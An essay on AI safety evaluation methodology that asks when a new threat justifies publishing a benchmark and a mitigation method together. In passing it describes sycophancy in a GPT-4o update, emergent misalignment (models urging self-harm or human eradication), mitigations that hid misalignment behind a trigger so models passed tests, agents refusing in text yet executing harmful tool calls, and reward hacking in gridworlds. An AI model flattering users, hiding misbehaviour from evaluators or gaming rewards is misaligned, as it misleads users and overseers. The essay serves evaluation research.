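# When a new AI safety problem justifies building a benchmark and a method together

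## Benchmarks, methods and the argument for building both

Some AI safety researchers build benchmarks, which measure how often a system does something harmful, and others build methods that make the harm rarer or easier to catch. Some papers introduce both and report how the new method scores on the new benchmark. The usual justification is that the threat was too new for a benchmark to exist, so the authors had to build one.

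The situation behind that defence does occur. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, as did a small trial with users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching neighbouring issues such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet reached the release process. The company began to withdraw the update within days of launch, then set about adding sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence. A model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the existing evaluations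 had missed, and the company built new evaluations and safeguards in response.

A small research team may find a harmful behaviour that no published test measures, and have an idea for reducing it. The team needs a test to find out whether the idea works, and once the test exists, it is tempting to publish the test and the method together.

### The terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed, reusable set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*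 (2021) adds the condition that a community of researchers has adopted the benchmark as a shared way to compare methods. By that standard, a test newly published in its makers' own paper is only a candidate, though such tests are commonly called benchmarks.

A *method* is a technique for reducing or detecting a safety problem, such as a training procedure or a filter. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built a method that watches an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools), looks up rules drawn from policy documents, and labels each action safe or unsafe. They also built a benchmark and tested the method on it, so *ShieldAgent* is a *joint paper*.

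A *reference baseline* is a simple, known technique run on a new benchmark to show what an ordinary attempt scores. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with more than text, uses a standing instruction to reject malicious or illegal requests and to rank that rule above later instructions. Across nine models and five domains, the instruction lowered the attack success rate in every reported pairing but did not bring it to zero. The instruction is too simple to be a research contribution, but it gives later teams a score to improve on.

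A *held-out test* consists of cases that played no part in building or tuning the method. *SafeAgent* (2025), which trains agents to handle risky situations safely, left two types of risk out of the training data and then tested on only those two. An *adaptive test* is harsher, because someone who knows how the method works designs the cases to break it. If a filter blocks requests that name a particular drug, an adaptive tester describes the drug without naming it. Dynamic benchmarks do something similar repeatedly, alternating between training models and collecting new adversarial cases. However, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under such schemes can stall after a few rounds.

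A *threat model* is a description of who or what might cause harm, and how. The launch-blocking safety tests that OpenAI describes were mostly based on a threat model in which a malicious user does direct harm. But sycophancy can occur without a malicious user. The user may be content and click the thumbs-up button, and the April update used those clicks as a training signal.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) criticize safety researchers for often using refusal rates as a proxy for real-world harm. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of the self-harm requests in a benchmark and 95.1% of the hateful or toxic ones. These scores are similar, but multiplying the share of requests that got through by how often people make such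 requests in real conversations gives an estimated exposure of about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate.

A common way to check construct validity is to see whether different tests of the same thing agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of mathematical reasoning, which has many benchmarks. If they measure the same thing, their scores should correlate more with each other than with scores for something else. A team working on a new threat cannot run this check if no other test for that threat exists. The lack of other tests, which justifies building the benchmark, also makes it harder to validate, and this seems to get less attention than it should.

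### Who usually makes the test

Machine learning has an older arrangement in which one group makes the test and other groups make the methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, needed to know whether the AI work it funded had made progress. DARPA adopted what researchers now call the common task framework. An organiser publishes training data and a well-defined problem, competing teams build systems to solve it, and a referee scores every system on test data the teams have never seen.

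The most obvious benefit of a shared test is comparability. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) points out that if two groups report different methods on different datasets, a reader cannot tell a better method from an easier test. A shared test also removes much of a team's discretion in reporting results. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) show how much that discretion can change a reported result. They trained a small neural network 1,000 times to fit a noisy curve on one stretch of the number line, changing only the random starting values, and scored each run on a wider stretch. Every run fitted the training data about equally well, but the error on the wider stretch ranged from about 29 to 185 and averaged about 67. A team that knew the test data could report only the luckiest run and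 more than halve its error without improving the method. Kutz and colleagues conclude that self-reporting is flawed in general, and their framework gives the hidden test data only to an outside referee.

Safety research follows a looser version of this practice. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) introduces a method for guarding agents and tests it on three benchmarks from earlier papers. One of them, R-Judge, holds 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them risky. The researchers ran the tests themselves, without a referee, and chose which part of one benchmark to use. But the test cases already existed, so nobody could have written them to suit the method. This is weaker protection than a hidden test, but still worth having. One of the five benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) valued safety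 benchmarks for much the same reason, saying they could hold model developers to account independently of the developers' own work.

A joint paper lacks that protection, at least for the new benchmark, because the same people write the cases, choose the scoring rule, pick the rival methods and decide when to stop tuning. They may do all of it honestly and well, but a reader can't easily tell whether they did.

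### Four premises

Chen and colleagues put the defence into a single clause when they introduce their benchmark "given the lack of guardrail benchmarks for agents". Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. No existing evaluation measures the threat.
2. Nobody can assess a method against the threat without an evaluation.
3. The benchmark and the method need to appear together.
4. The authors' own test can support their claims about their method.

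Almost nobody disputes premise 2. To say that a technique reduces a behaviour, someone has to observe how much of it there was before and after. A mathematical proof could sometimes replace the observation, but proofs about what a large language model will do are hard to produce. However, the premise doesn't establish that a team needs a benchmark. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, now counts user studies, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evaluation alongside benchmarks, so a team could accept premise 2 and run a careful user study instead.

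Premise 1 is the *gap claim*, and it is often plausible. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks that researchers had defined in advance, and only two look for entirely unforeseen ones. Disputes arise over what a team means by saying there is no benchmark. Chen and colleagues go on to describe the existing benchmarks as small, narrow in the risks they cover and short on explicit definitions, but they also run their method on three of them. The gap was therefore in the benchmarks' quality, which may well justify building a better one but doesn't show that the method would otherwise have gone untested.

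Premise 3 is about publishing, and the team has alternatives to joint publication. It could release the benchmark with a reference baseline, as *MMA-SafetyBench* does, and let others compete. It could also release the method with a modest evaluation and leave the benchmark to someone else. Joint publication may achieve something that these alternatives do not, but showing this takes a separate argument, because the novelty of the threat does not establish it.

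Premise 4 is where most of the disagreement belongs. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of an inference from benchmark scores as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The scores in a joint paper are as real as any other scores, and the trouble sits in A. Even for the modest conclusion that a model will do about as well on fresh cases of the same kind, the test data must be independent of the models under test, the cases must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. A team that writes test cases while it tunes its method, and looks at the scores in between, will struggle to claim the independence, even if no test case ever enters the training data. The cases have adapted to the method a little, or the method to the cases. Biostatisticians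 have a name for the wider problem, "inventor bias", which Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues (2022), in *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics*, give as a reason for caution when a paper introduces a method and also demonstrates its superiority. There is direct evidence that authors overrate their own methods.

A new threat makes premise 1 true and premise 3 somewhat more urgent. It doesn't support premise 4 and, if anything, weakens it, because readers have no second test on which to check the result.

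### Three kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what the paper claims. A joint paper can make any of three claims: an *existence claim*, that the problem is real and measurable; a *tractability claim*, that something reduces the problem; and a *superiority claim*, that the paper's own method reduces it better than the alternatives.

Heinze and colleagues draw a comparable distinction for statistical methods, modeled on the phases of drug trials. In the first phase, a method has a theoretical justification or is the first solution offered to a problem. In the second, it works in a narrow setting. In the third, researchers compare it with alternatives across a wide range of settings, and by the fourth they know when to prefer it and when to avoid it. A first method for a new safety problem is almost by definition in the first or second phase, so showing that it outperforms alternatives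 and learning where it doesn't are tasks for the third and fourth phases.

In an invented example, a team notices that when an AI agent hands a half-finished job to a second agent, it tends to leave mistakes out of the handover note. No test measures this, so the team writes 400 jobs, plants a mistake in the first half of each, and finds that current models omit the mistake from 35% of the notes. It then trains a small checking model that rereads the log and adds whatever the note left out, which lowers the omission rate to 8%. For comparison, the team tries a one-line instruction to list every error so far, which lowers the rate to 15%.

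The 35% rate nearly settles the claim that the problem exists, because anyone can find the mistake in the logs and see that the note omits it, without relying on the checking model. A sceptic might fairly object, on grounds of construct validity, that agents treat planted mistakes differently from their own. The team can answer this by collecting some natural mistakes. The evidence for tractability also looks decent, because two very different interventions each cut the rate by more than half.

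The claim that the checker is better than the instruction is harder to support, because the team spent three months tuning the checker on jobs of this kind and ten minutes writing the instruction. Most of the planted mistakes were also arithmetic slips, which a model finds easily when it rereads a log. If a second group planted errors of judgement, such as a wrong guess about what the client wanted, the instruction might do as well as the checker or better. Any part of the checker's lead that disappeared on the second group's jobs would be *home advantage*, which can't be estimated from the first paper alone. Chance is a smaller concern, since the difference between 8% and 15% on 400 jobs is about three standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent.

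The team was right to build both, because without the 400 jobs it could not have told whether the checker did anything. Whether to publish both in one paper is a separate decision, which depends partly on whether other groups would start on the problem sooner if the jobs came out first. Neither decision changes how much a reader can learn from the 8% and the 15%. If the team had released the jobs in March and the checker in September, but still tuned the checker on those jobs throughout, the comparison would be just as weak. A joint paper could offer strong evidence if, say, a second group had written 200 jobs of its own and settled how to score them before seeing the checker.

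## When a threat has no existing evaluation

A new threat may still change the score on an old test, so novelty alone doesn't show that no existing evaluation measures the threat, though papers often cite it as support for that claim. Researchers may also have discussed a threat for years without anyone building a test for it. When a paper does argue from novelty, it matters what exactly is new.

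Sometimes a threat has no existing evaluation because the behaviour itself is new. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained to write insecure code began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Nobody had written a test for it, so a gap in existing evaluations was likely. But a test written for another purpose might still detect the change, and someone has to run the existing tests to find out.

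In other cases, a familiar behaviour appears in a new setting. Chat tests have long measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, but an agent may refuse a request in words and still carry it out through a tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared words and actions on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, words and actions differed on as many as 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same split within a single turn. Of the harmful tool calls that seven freely downloadable models let through, 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal. These results support a gap claim about chat tests because they show that the tests misjudge safety when models can call tools.

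A team may also take a known behaviour and measure it in a new way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment that covers eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy. Its 3,202 items come from established benchmarks, and the procedure is most of what is new. The researchers test a model on these items before and after *fine-tuning* (further training on a narrow dataset). For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. They then discard any item on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it.

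Domingues and colleagues argue that existing safety benchmarks can't isolate the effects of fine-tuning, because they measure a model's safety at one moment and so mix those effects with whatever was there before. This is a fair criticism of how people use those benchmarks, but anyone can run an old benchmark before and after fine-tuning and subtract the scores. A new way of measuring supports the claim that existing measurements are poor, which is often true and worth acting on, but not the claim that they are missing.

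The claim that no existing evaluation covers a threat can rest on a new behaviour or a new setting, but usually not on a new way of measuring. Even a new behaviour or setting is only a reason to suspect that an evaluation is missing.

### What safety benchmarks cover

The best evidence on how often this suspicion is right is probably the review of 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues first released in January 2026. They searched the main machine learning, language processing and AI ethics venues, along with a preprint server, for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy". After filtering the abstracts by hand, they coded the benchmarks in batches. By the 160th benchmark, they had stopped finding new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, but they continued to 210 to make sure. Two authors tested the coding scheme on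 ten items and discussed their disagreements. The team then divided the work, and a second author checked each assignment.

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by the risks they test, using four groups based on whether researchers are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| Risk tested | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts |
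| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | Automated searches for new ways round a model's safeguards |
| Documented elsewhere, rarely carried into safety tests | 5 | Failures on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Agents that start to copy one another when they interact |

These counts partly support a team that claims a gap. Yu and colleagues write that failures in tool use and multi-step reasoning remain largely unexplored, and 143 of the 210 benchmarks test a model through isolated, single exchanges. Safety benchmarks seldom cover out-of-distribution detection (noticing inputs unlike the training data), though it is well studied. A team that studies agents working for hours has good reason to suspect that no existing benchmark will fit.

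The same counts should make a reader wary of claims that a threat has no existing evaluation. The field has real gaps, but most new benchmarks don't fill them. Four out of five benchmarks test risks that researchers already knew and understood. If the people who built them said the threat was too new to have a test, most of them were exaggerating.

This argument has limits. A known risk may still lack a test, as when every test for hate speech is in English and a team needs one in Amharic. The figure of two is also low partly because it is hard to write a fixed task for a failure nobody has imagined. Both exceptions used open-ended methods, such as having language models write the test questions. And once someone has named a risk, every later benchmark for it counts as testing a known risk, so EMERGE would presumably be counted with the 170.

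Yu and colleagues describe their counts as "indicative trends" and stopped when they found no new patterns. That is a sensible way to study how people build benchmarks, but it doesn't produce a complete list. Their search would also miss a set of questions published in a paper that never uses the word "benchmark" in its title or abstract. The review therefore can't show that any particular threat lacks a test. *Mind the GAP* (2026), another study of models that refuse in text and then make the forbidden tool call, reports that no benchmark scores the text response and the tool call together. It cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, presumably the one by Yu and colleagues. The citation gives the claim some support, but their published coding table has no column for tool calls, so a reader would still want to know who checked for them, and how.

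Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so a team checking whether any of them tests for its threat often has to read the test items.

### What would establish a gap

Yu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes a requirement, which they rate as low effort, to compare coverage with earlier benchmarks and document the differences. Their example is AIR 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. Its makers arranged the categories in levels, mapped three earlier benchmarks onto them, and found that the most comprehensive covered only 71% of the third-level categories. The omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups.

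A mapping like this is useful, and other people can check it, but it compares only category labels, so it can't establish on its own that a measurement is missing. A benchmark may contain items that expose discrimination even if it has no category by that name, and if it does have the category, the items may be too easy to expose anything.

To show that a threat has no existing evaluation, a team first needs to document its search. It should publish where it looked, which terms it used, when it searched, and which candidates it rejected and why. The search should include tests that nobody calls benchmarks, such as question sets in the appendices of papers about the underlying phenomenon.

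The team should then run the nearest existing tests on systems that show the behaviour and on comparable systems that don't. In the earlier invented example of agents that leave mistakes out of their handover notes, the team would run two or three established agent benchmarks on agents that omit many mistakes and on agents that omit few.

Finally, the team has to show that those tests miss the behaviour. This requires both independent evidence that the behaviour occurs, such as logs that a reader can check, and test scores that don't separate the affected systems from the unaffected ones. A null result from a very small test is weak evidence. With 50 cases per agent and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two agents is about ten percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of that size.

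OpenAI's experience with the sycophantic GPT-4o update meets the last two conditions almost by accident, because its standard evaluations generally looked good while users could see the sycophancy. Few research papers offer as much. AgentTrust, for example, lists several existing agent benchmarks and builds its own, but readers can't tell from the list what the existing benchmarks would have missed.

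The conditions apply when a paper claims that nothing else could have measured the threat. A team that has only just noticed something odd needs to write some questions of its own to find the behaviour, and requiring a literature search before then seems unreasonable.

### Emergent misalignment as a hard case

Emergent misalignment is a very new behaviour, so it should be a favourable case for the claim that no existing evaluation covers the threat. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code. According to Domingues and colleagues, the trained model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

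The original evaluation consisted largely of questions the team had written. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reuses the evaluation, lists its files. These contain the main open-ended questions, variants of them that ask for answers as structured data or code, and 48 questions the team had registered in advance. They also include 20 factual questions that the model answers under different instructions about lying, and eight questions about its own identity.

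In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and ran three established benchmarks alongside these questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. Machiavelli scores how ethically a model pursues its goals in text-based games. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests that a model should refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote their own test of 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. The table compares the model trained on insecure code with a control trained on secure code. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives the published differences, which rounding sometimes shifts by a tenth.

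| Test | Origin | Secure code | Insecure code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception questions | Original team | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Earlier benchmark | 83.0% | 63.5% | 19.5 |
| Machiavelli | Earlier benchmark | 80.8% | 66.9% | 13.8 |
| 240 sentence completions | Schreiber and Goldstein | 90.4% | 77.0% | 13.4 |
| 8 open-ended questions | Original team | 95.7% | 84.1% | 11.7 |
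| 48 pre-registered questions | Original team | 89.9% | 83.4% | 6.5 |
| StrongREJECT | Earlier benchmark | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1.0 |

The rows use different scales, so the table doesn't rank the tests by sensitivity. An average can also hide rare but alarming answers. On the eight open-ended questions, 7.5% of the insecure model's responses counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the control's. The size of an effect also depends on the choice of control. Training on secure code raised the TruthfulQA score above the original model's 75.5%, so the insecure model scored 19.5 points below the control but only 12 below the original.

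Still, two of the three established benchmarks clearly moved. Taken literally, the claim that no existing evaluation registers emergent misalignment is false.

But a safety team would most likely have tried StrongREJECT, the benchmark whose score barely changed, because earlier work had mostly found that the danger of fine-tuning is that it makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model still refused 98.1% of the time, so the team would have concluded that little had changed.

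Nobody could have worked out what was wrong from a lower TruthfulQA score, either. A lower score means that a model gives more false answers, which a reader would probably attribute to general damage from fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein's results on 12 openly available models show that the two problems are only loosely connected. They trained nearly every model twice with different random seeds and counted the runs in which insecure code made a significant difference. TruthfulQA scores got worse in 13 runs and scores on their own sentence-completion test in 7, but both got worse in only 5. If we treat the sentence-completion test as the standard, TruthfulQA would have caught five of seven cases and raised eight false alarms. These figures are rough because the standard is Schreiber and Goldstein's own test.

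A defensible claim about the gap in evaluations for emergent misalignment would therefore be narrower than usual. It would be that refusal tests miss the problem, and that scores on truthfulness and ethics tests change without identifying it. This is enough to justify writing new questions, and readers can check each part.

The new questions also had problems. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original team chose its eight main questions after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour, and the misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on the 48 the team had fixed in advance. Both rates support the claim that the behaviour exists, but the first makes it look much more common. Later researchers found that some questions could prompt answers about the training subject. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives the example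 of asking a model trained on risky financial advice how to make a quick buck. A reckless answer would only show what the model was trained to do, so the study adds a check on whether each answer falls outside the training subject.

### How the mitigations followed

The original study left training-time fixes to future work, and other groups later developed them. Schreiber and Goldstein describe several. Inoculation prompting, which changes the training data to suppress the unwanted behaviour, cut its rate from about 20% to about 3% on GPT-4.1-mini, though targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Concept-aware fine-tuning achieved roughly a tenfold reduction on two models, but it requires people to interpret each model's internal features separately. By the time of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a team with a new method could use tests written by others. That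 paper tests a further mitigation on questions from the original study and on the full StrongREJECT set, along with other evaluations.

Schreiber and Goldstein's own, simpler proposal is to stop the training early. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they found a stopping point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was not yet significantly misaligned. However, they used the same 240 prompts to choose each stopping point and to judge the model safe, so part of this success results from the selection itself.

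TruthfulQA, an older benchmark, is a useful check on the new test. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last safe point was step 36 of 40 on the new test but step 3 on TruthfulQA, when the model had learned about 6% of the task. A team using only the new test would have stopped at step 36 and missed the loss of truthfulness.

A mitigation can also leave a known behaviour with no test that detects it. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some interventions hid emergent misalignment without removing it, so that models passed the standard evaluations and then misbehaved when the context contained a particular trigger. Emergent misalignment has had a name and several tests for over a year, but a test that measured it well in 2025 may not measure it in a model that has since had such an intervention.

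### Comparison tables

Papers often use a table to argue that existing benchmarks leave a gap, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each desirable feature. The new benchmark comes last and is the only one with the right entry in every column.

A table in *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares seven robot benchmarks by task type and relevance to safety. It marks five earlier benchmarks, which test navigation or object handling, as not safety-relevant. SafeAgentBench is safety-relevant but tests planning. Only the benchmark introduced in *ANNIE* combines object handling with safety.

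In a table that compares benchmarks by their features, it is easy to find a combination that no existing benchmark has. Ten yes-or-no columns allow 1,024 combinations, so twenty existing benchmarks leave at least 1,004 unused. Authors choose the columns after deciding what to build, and with enough columns almost any benchmark is unique. Huang and colleagues use only two columns, which makes their table more meaningful than most.

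They also choose the rows. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 datasets and benchmarks for AI systems that act in physical or simulated environments, including Safety Gym (2019) and Safety-Gymnasium (2023), which penalise an agent for running into hazards. Neither appears in Huang and colleagues' table. Adding them might well leave the crucial combination empty, but the reader would see that people had been measuring unsafe behaviour in simulated agents for years, and might ask whether those measures would also work for a robot arm.

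Even a complete table of other benchmarks' features doesn't show what would happen if someone ran them. Suppose a robot scores well on a test of safe planning and on a test of handling objects. It might still hurt someone, because a sensible plan doesn't stop an arm from swinging too fast. Or the two scores together might predict its safety quite well, in which case a new benchmark combining the two would add little. The only way to find out is to run the existing tests.

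Liu and colleagues state their gaps in a more useful form. Some robots have a checker that predicts whether a planned movement is safe before the robot carries it out. Existing benchmarks record the harm that an agent incurs, but according to the survey, none reports how often a checker approves an action that turns out to be unsafe. Reporting this would require matched records of the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the outcome, which no public benchmark provides. A reader could refute this claim with a single counterexample, and a team that wants to fill the gap knows what to record.

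Evaluating two behaviors together sometimes measures something that separate evaluations miss. *Mind the GAP* argues that separate scores for text refusals and harmful tool calls can't show how often the two coincide. It gives the example of a model that refuses 60% of requests in text and completes the harmful action on 80%, which it says could mean almost no overlap or almost total overlap. On a single set of requests, those figures actually force an overlap of at least 40%, but the point holds. If both rates were 50%, the overlap could be anything from zero to 50%. With no overlap, the model would carry out exactly the requests it agreed to, while with 50% overlap it would refuse in words every request it carried out.

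A benchmark that reports only separate averages for a model's words and its tool calls doesn't show how often a behavior in one occurs together with a behavior in the other. A team can measure this without writing new tasks if the logs of an existing agent benchmark record both the words and the tool calls. The team can then count the cases where the two behaviors occur together and publish a new scoring rule for the old tasks.

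## Why the benchmark and the method might belong in one paper

Since the novelty of a threat doesn't oblige a team to publish its test and its method together, anyone who defends the joint paper needs other reasons for it. Four deserve attention:

- A working method shows that the benchmark's tasks have a solution.
- Its scores show that the benchmark can tell good attempts from bad ones.
- Building it exposes faults in the test.
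- Models change every few months, so publishing one piece at a time takes too long.

For each of these reasons except the worry about delay, running a reference baseline is an alternative to building a new method. A baseline takes less work, and nobody's reputation depends on its score.

### Showing that the tasks have a solution

If every system fails a new test, a reader can't tell whether the tasks are hard or impossible. They may be impossible because the labels are wrong or because two requirements contradict each other. A method that succeeds shows that the tasks can be done.

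Designers can often remove it without inventing anything. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) covered eight safety problems with small environments for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. It sees its reward but not a separate *performance function*, which scores how well it does what the designers actually want.

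In one environment, a box blocks the shortest route to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step loses one. The agent can take the short route, which pushes the box into a corner where it stays stuck, or a longer route that pushes it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the rewards as 45 for the short route and 43 for the long one. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, so the short route's performance score is only 35.

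Leike and colleagues proposed no method. They trained two existing algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In four environments, both earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden function. In one of the four, the agent earned a reward for each tomato plant that looked watered, and both algorithms learned to stand in a bucket that made every plant look watered. The team drew a line on each graph at the highest achievable performance to show that a better result was possible.

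A defender of pairing can reply that a safe route the designer can see may still be impossible for any agent to learn, since the agent never sees the performance function. Leike and colleagues expected readers to call the problems unfair. They could answer only by suggesting where solutions might come from, such as a general preference for reversible actions or feedback from people. A working method would have been a better answer, but they published the benchmark without one.

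In return, they got a test that favoured neither algorithm. They expected both to fail on the problems with a hidden goal, because neither had a mechanism for handling one. Researchers have also kept using the environments. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them among the field's benchmarks, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions to test language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tries a new method for language-model agents on five of them, alongside five text scenarios that its own team wrote. Nobody in 2017 could have designed the environments to favour this method, but a reader might wonder whether the new scenarios favour it.

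### Two goals that conflict

A working method has more to demonstrate when a test has two conflicting goals. The designer can usually show how to achieve either goal alone, but not how far an agent can achieve both at once.

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in a joint paper in 2023, is a test of this kind. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses from a list of actions. Labels mark thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and killing, as well as gains in power and harm to other characters. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) quotes a scene in which an old enemy holds the player at gunpoint until a friend distracts him. The player can then shoot the enemy, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. The game rewards eliminating the enemy, so an agent trained only on the game's rewards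 has an incentive to shoot.

Pan and colleagues paired the games with two ways of steering agents. For language models, they wrote a prompt that asks the model to behave like a good person and not to lie, steal or hurt others. For reinforcement-learning agents, they used an *artificial conscience*, a language model that scores every available action for harm. If the score passes a threshold, training lowers the value that the agent attaches to the action:

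Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[f(s, a) > γ]

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects from action a in situation s, f is the harm score, γ is the threshold and λ is the size of the penalty. The term 1[…] equals one when the harm score is above the threshold and zero otherwise.

*AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original results as showing that agents trained without ethical guardrails achieved the most and behaved the worst. Swoboda and Lauwaert found that the conscience improved behaviour in ten of the thirteen categories but made deception, betrayal and trespassing worse. They suggest that the conscience's training data didn't clearly mark white lies as wrong.

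In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) later trained agents on ten of the thirty test games, using the conscience model from the original code. They compared this approach with their own method, which adjusts the agent's choices as it plays without changing its training. They also ran an oracle, an agent that reads the benchmark's labels and avoids anything labeled unethical. Points in the table are a percentage of those available, and the other columns are scaled so that a random player scores 100.

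| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Mujtaba and colleagues' method, half strength | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Mujtaba and colleagues' method, full strength | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

The oracle shows that an agent can avoid many of the violations, but it scores hardly better than a random player. The artificial conscience kept 93% of the points and removed about nine-tenths of the violations above the random player's level. A list of correct answers could not have shown that an agent can do both. The newer method has fewer violations, but at full strength it plays no better than chance, so the 2023 method still compares rather well on the trade-off. Some details seem fragile, though, because the conscience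 reduced deception and trespassing in these ten games, while both had got worse in the original results.

This is good evidence for publishing a benchmark with a method that works, but the method needn't be new. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a joint paper from 2021 with 25 text games, had already used an artificial conscience, and two researchers, Hendrycks and Zou, worked on both papers. The ethics prompt is a plain instruction. By 2023 both techniques were close to being reference baselines, and they could show that the trade-off was manageable without being presented as new.

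Researchers have since used the games for purposes unrelated to either technique. *BELLS* (2024) used records of agents playing them to test safeguards, while noting that the games don't aim to be a realistic setting for harm. A model trained on insecure code also scored worse on the games than one trained on secure code, so they detected emergent misalignment, a problem nobody had in mind in 2023.

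### Showing that the scores mean something

If all methods score about the same on a benchmark, nobody can use it to choose between them. A method that clearly beats the others seems to show that the benchmark is sensitive to quality.

This argument is circular. The team uses its method's high score as evidence that the test can identify good methods, and then uses the same score as evidence that the method is good. A better way to check the test is to run it on two systems that somebody can rank in advance.

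*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test in which an agent can drink whisky on its way to a pot of gold. The whisky earns 5 extra points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. A learning rule called Sarsa takes this randomness into account, so in theory an agent using it should learn to avoid the whisky. Q-learning values each step as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, so an agent using it should drink. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow with each rule and got this result. The test therefore distinguished between two learning rules that the team hadn't invented.

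But testing two known systems can't show how far a new one could improve on the better of them. If a simple baseline already gets the highest possible score, the benchmark is of little use from the start. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) faced this problem with a very simple baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

A neural network that sorts images usually ends in a *softmax*, a step that turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are a poor guide to how much to trust the answer. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its highest probability averaged 91%. But they found that this highest probability tends to be lower when the network is wrong, or when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Their baseline therefore flags an input as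 suspect when its highest probability is low.

They built their tests mostly from existing datasets. To test for unfamiliar inputs, they trained a network on one dataset and mixed examples from another into the test data. They measured success by the chance that the detector scores a random normal input above a random abnormal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The baseline detector reached 95% when photographs of scenes were mixed into a standard set of small images. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it reached 80% on tweets but only 61% on blog posts, which are closer to newspapers in style.

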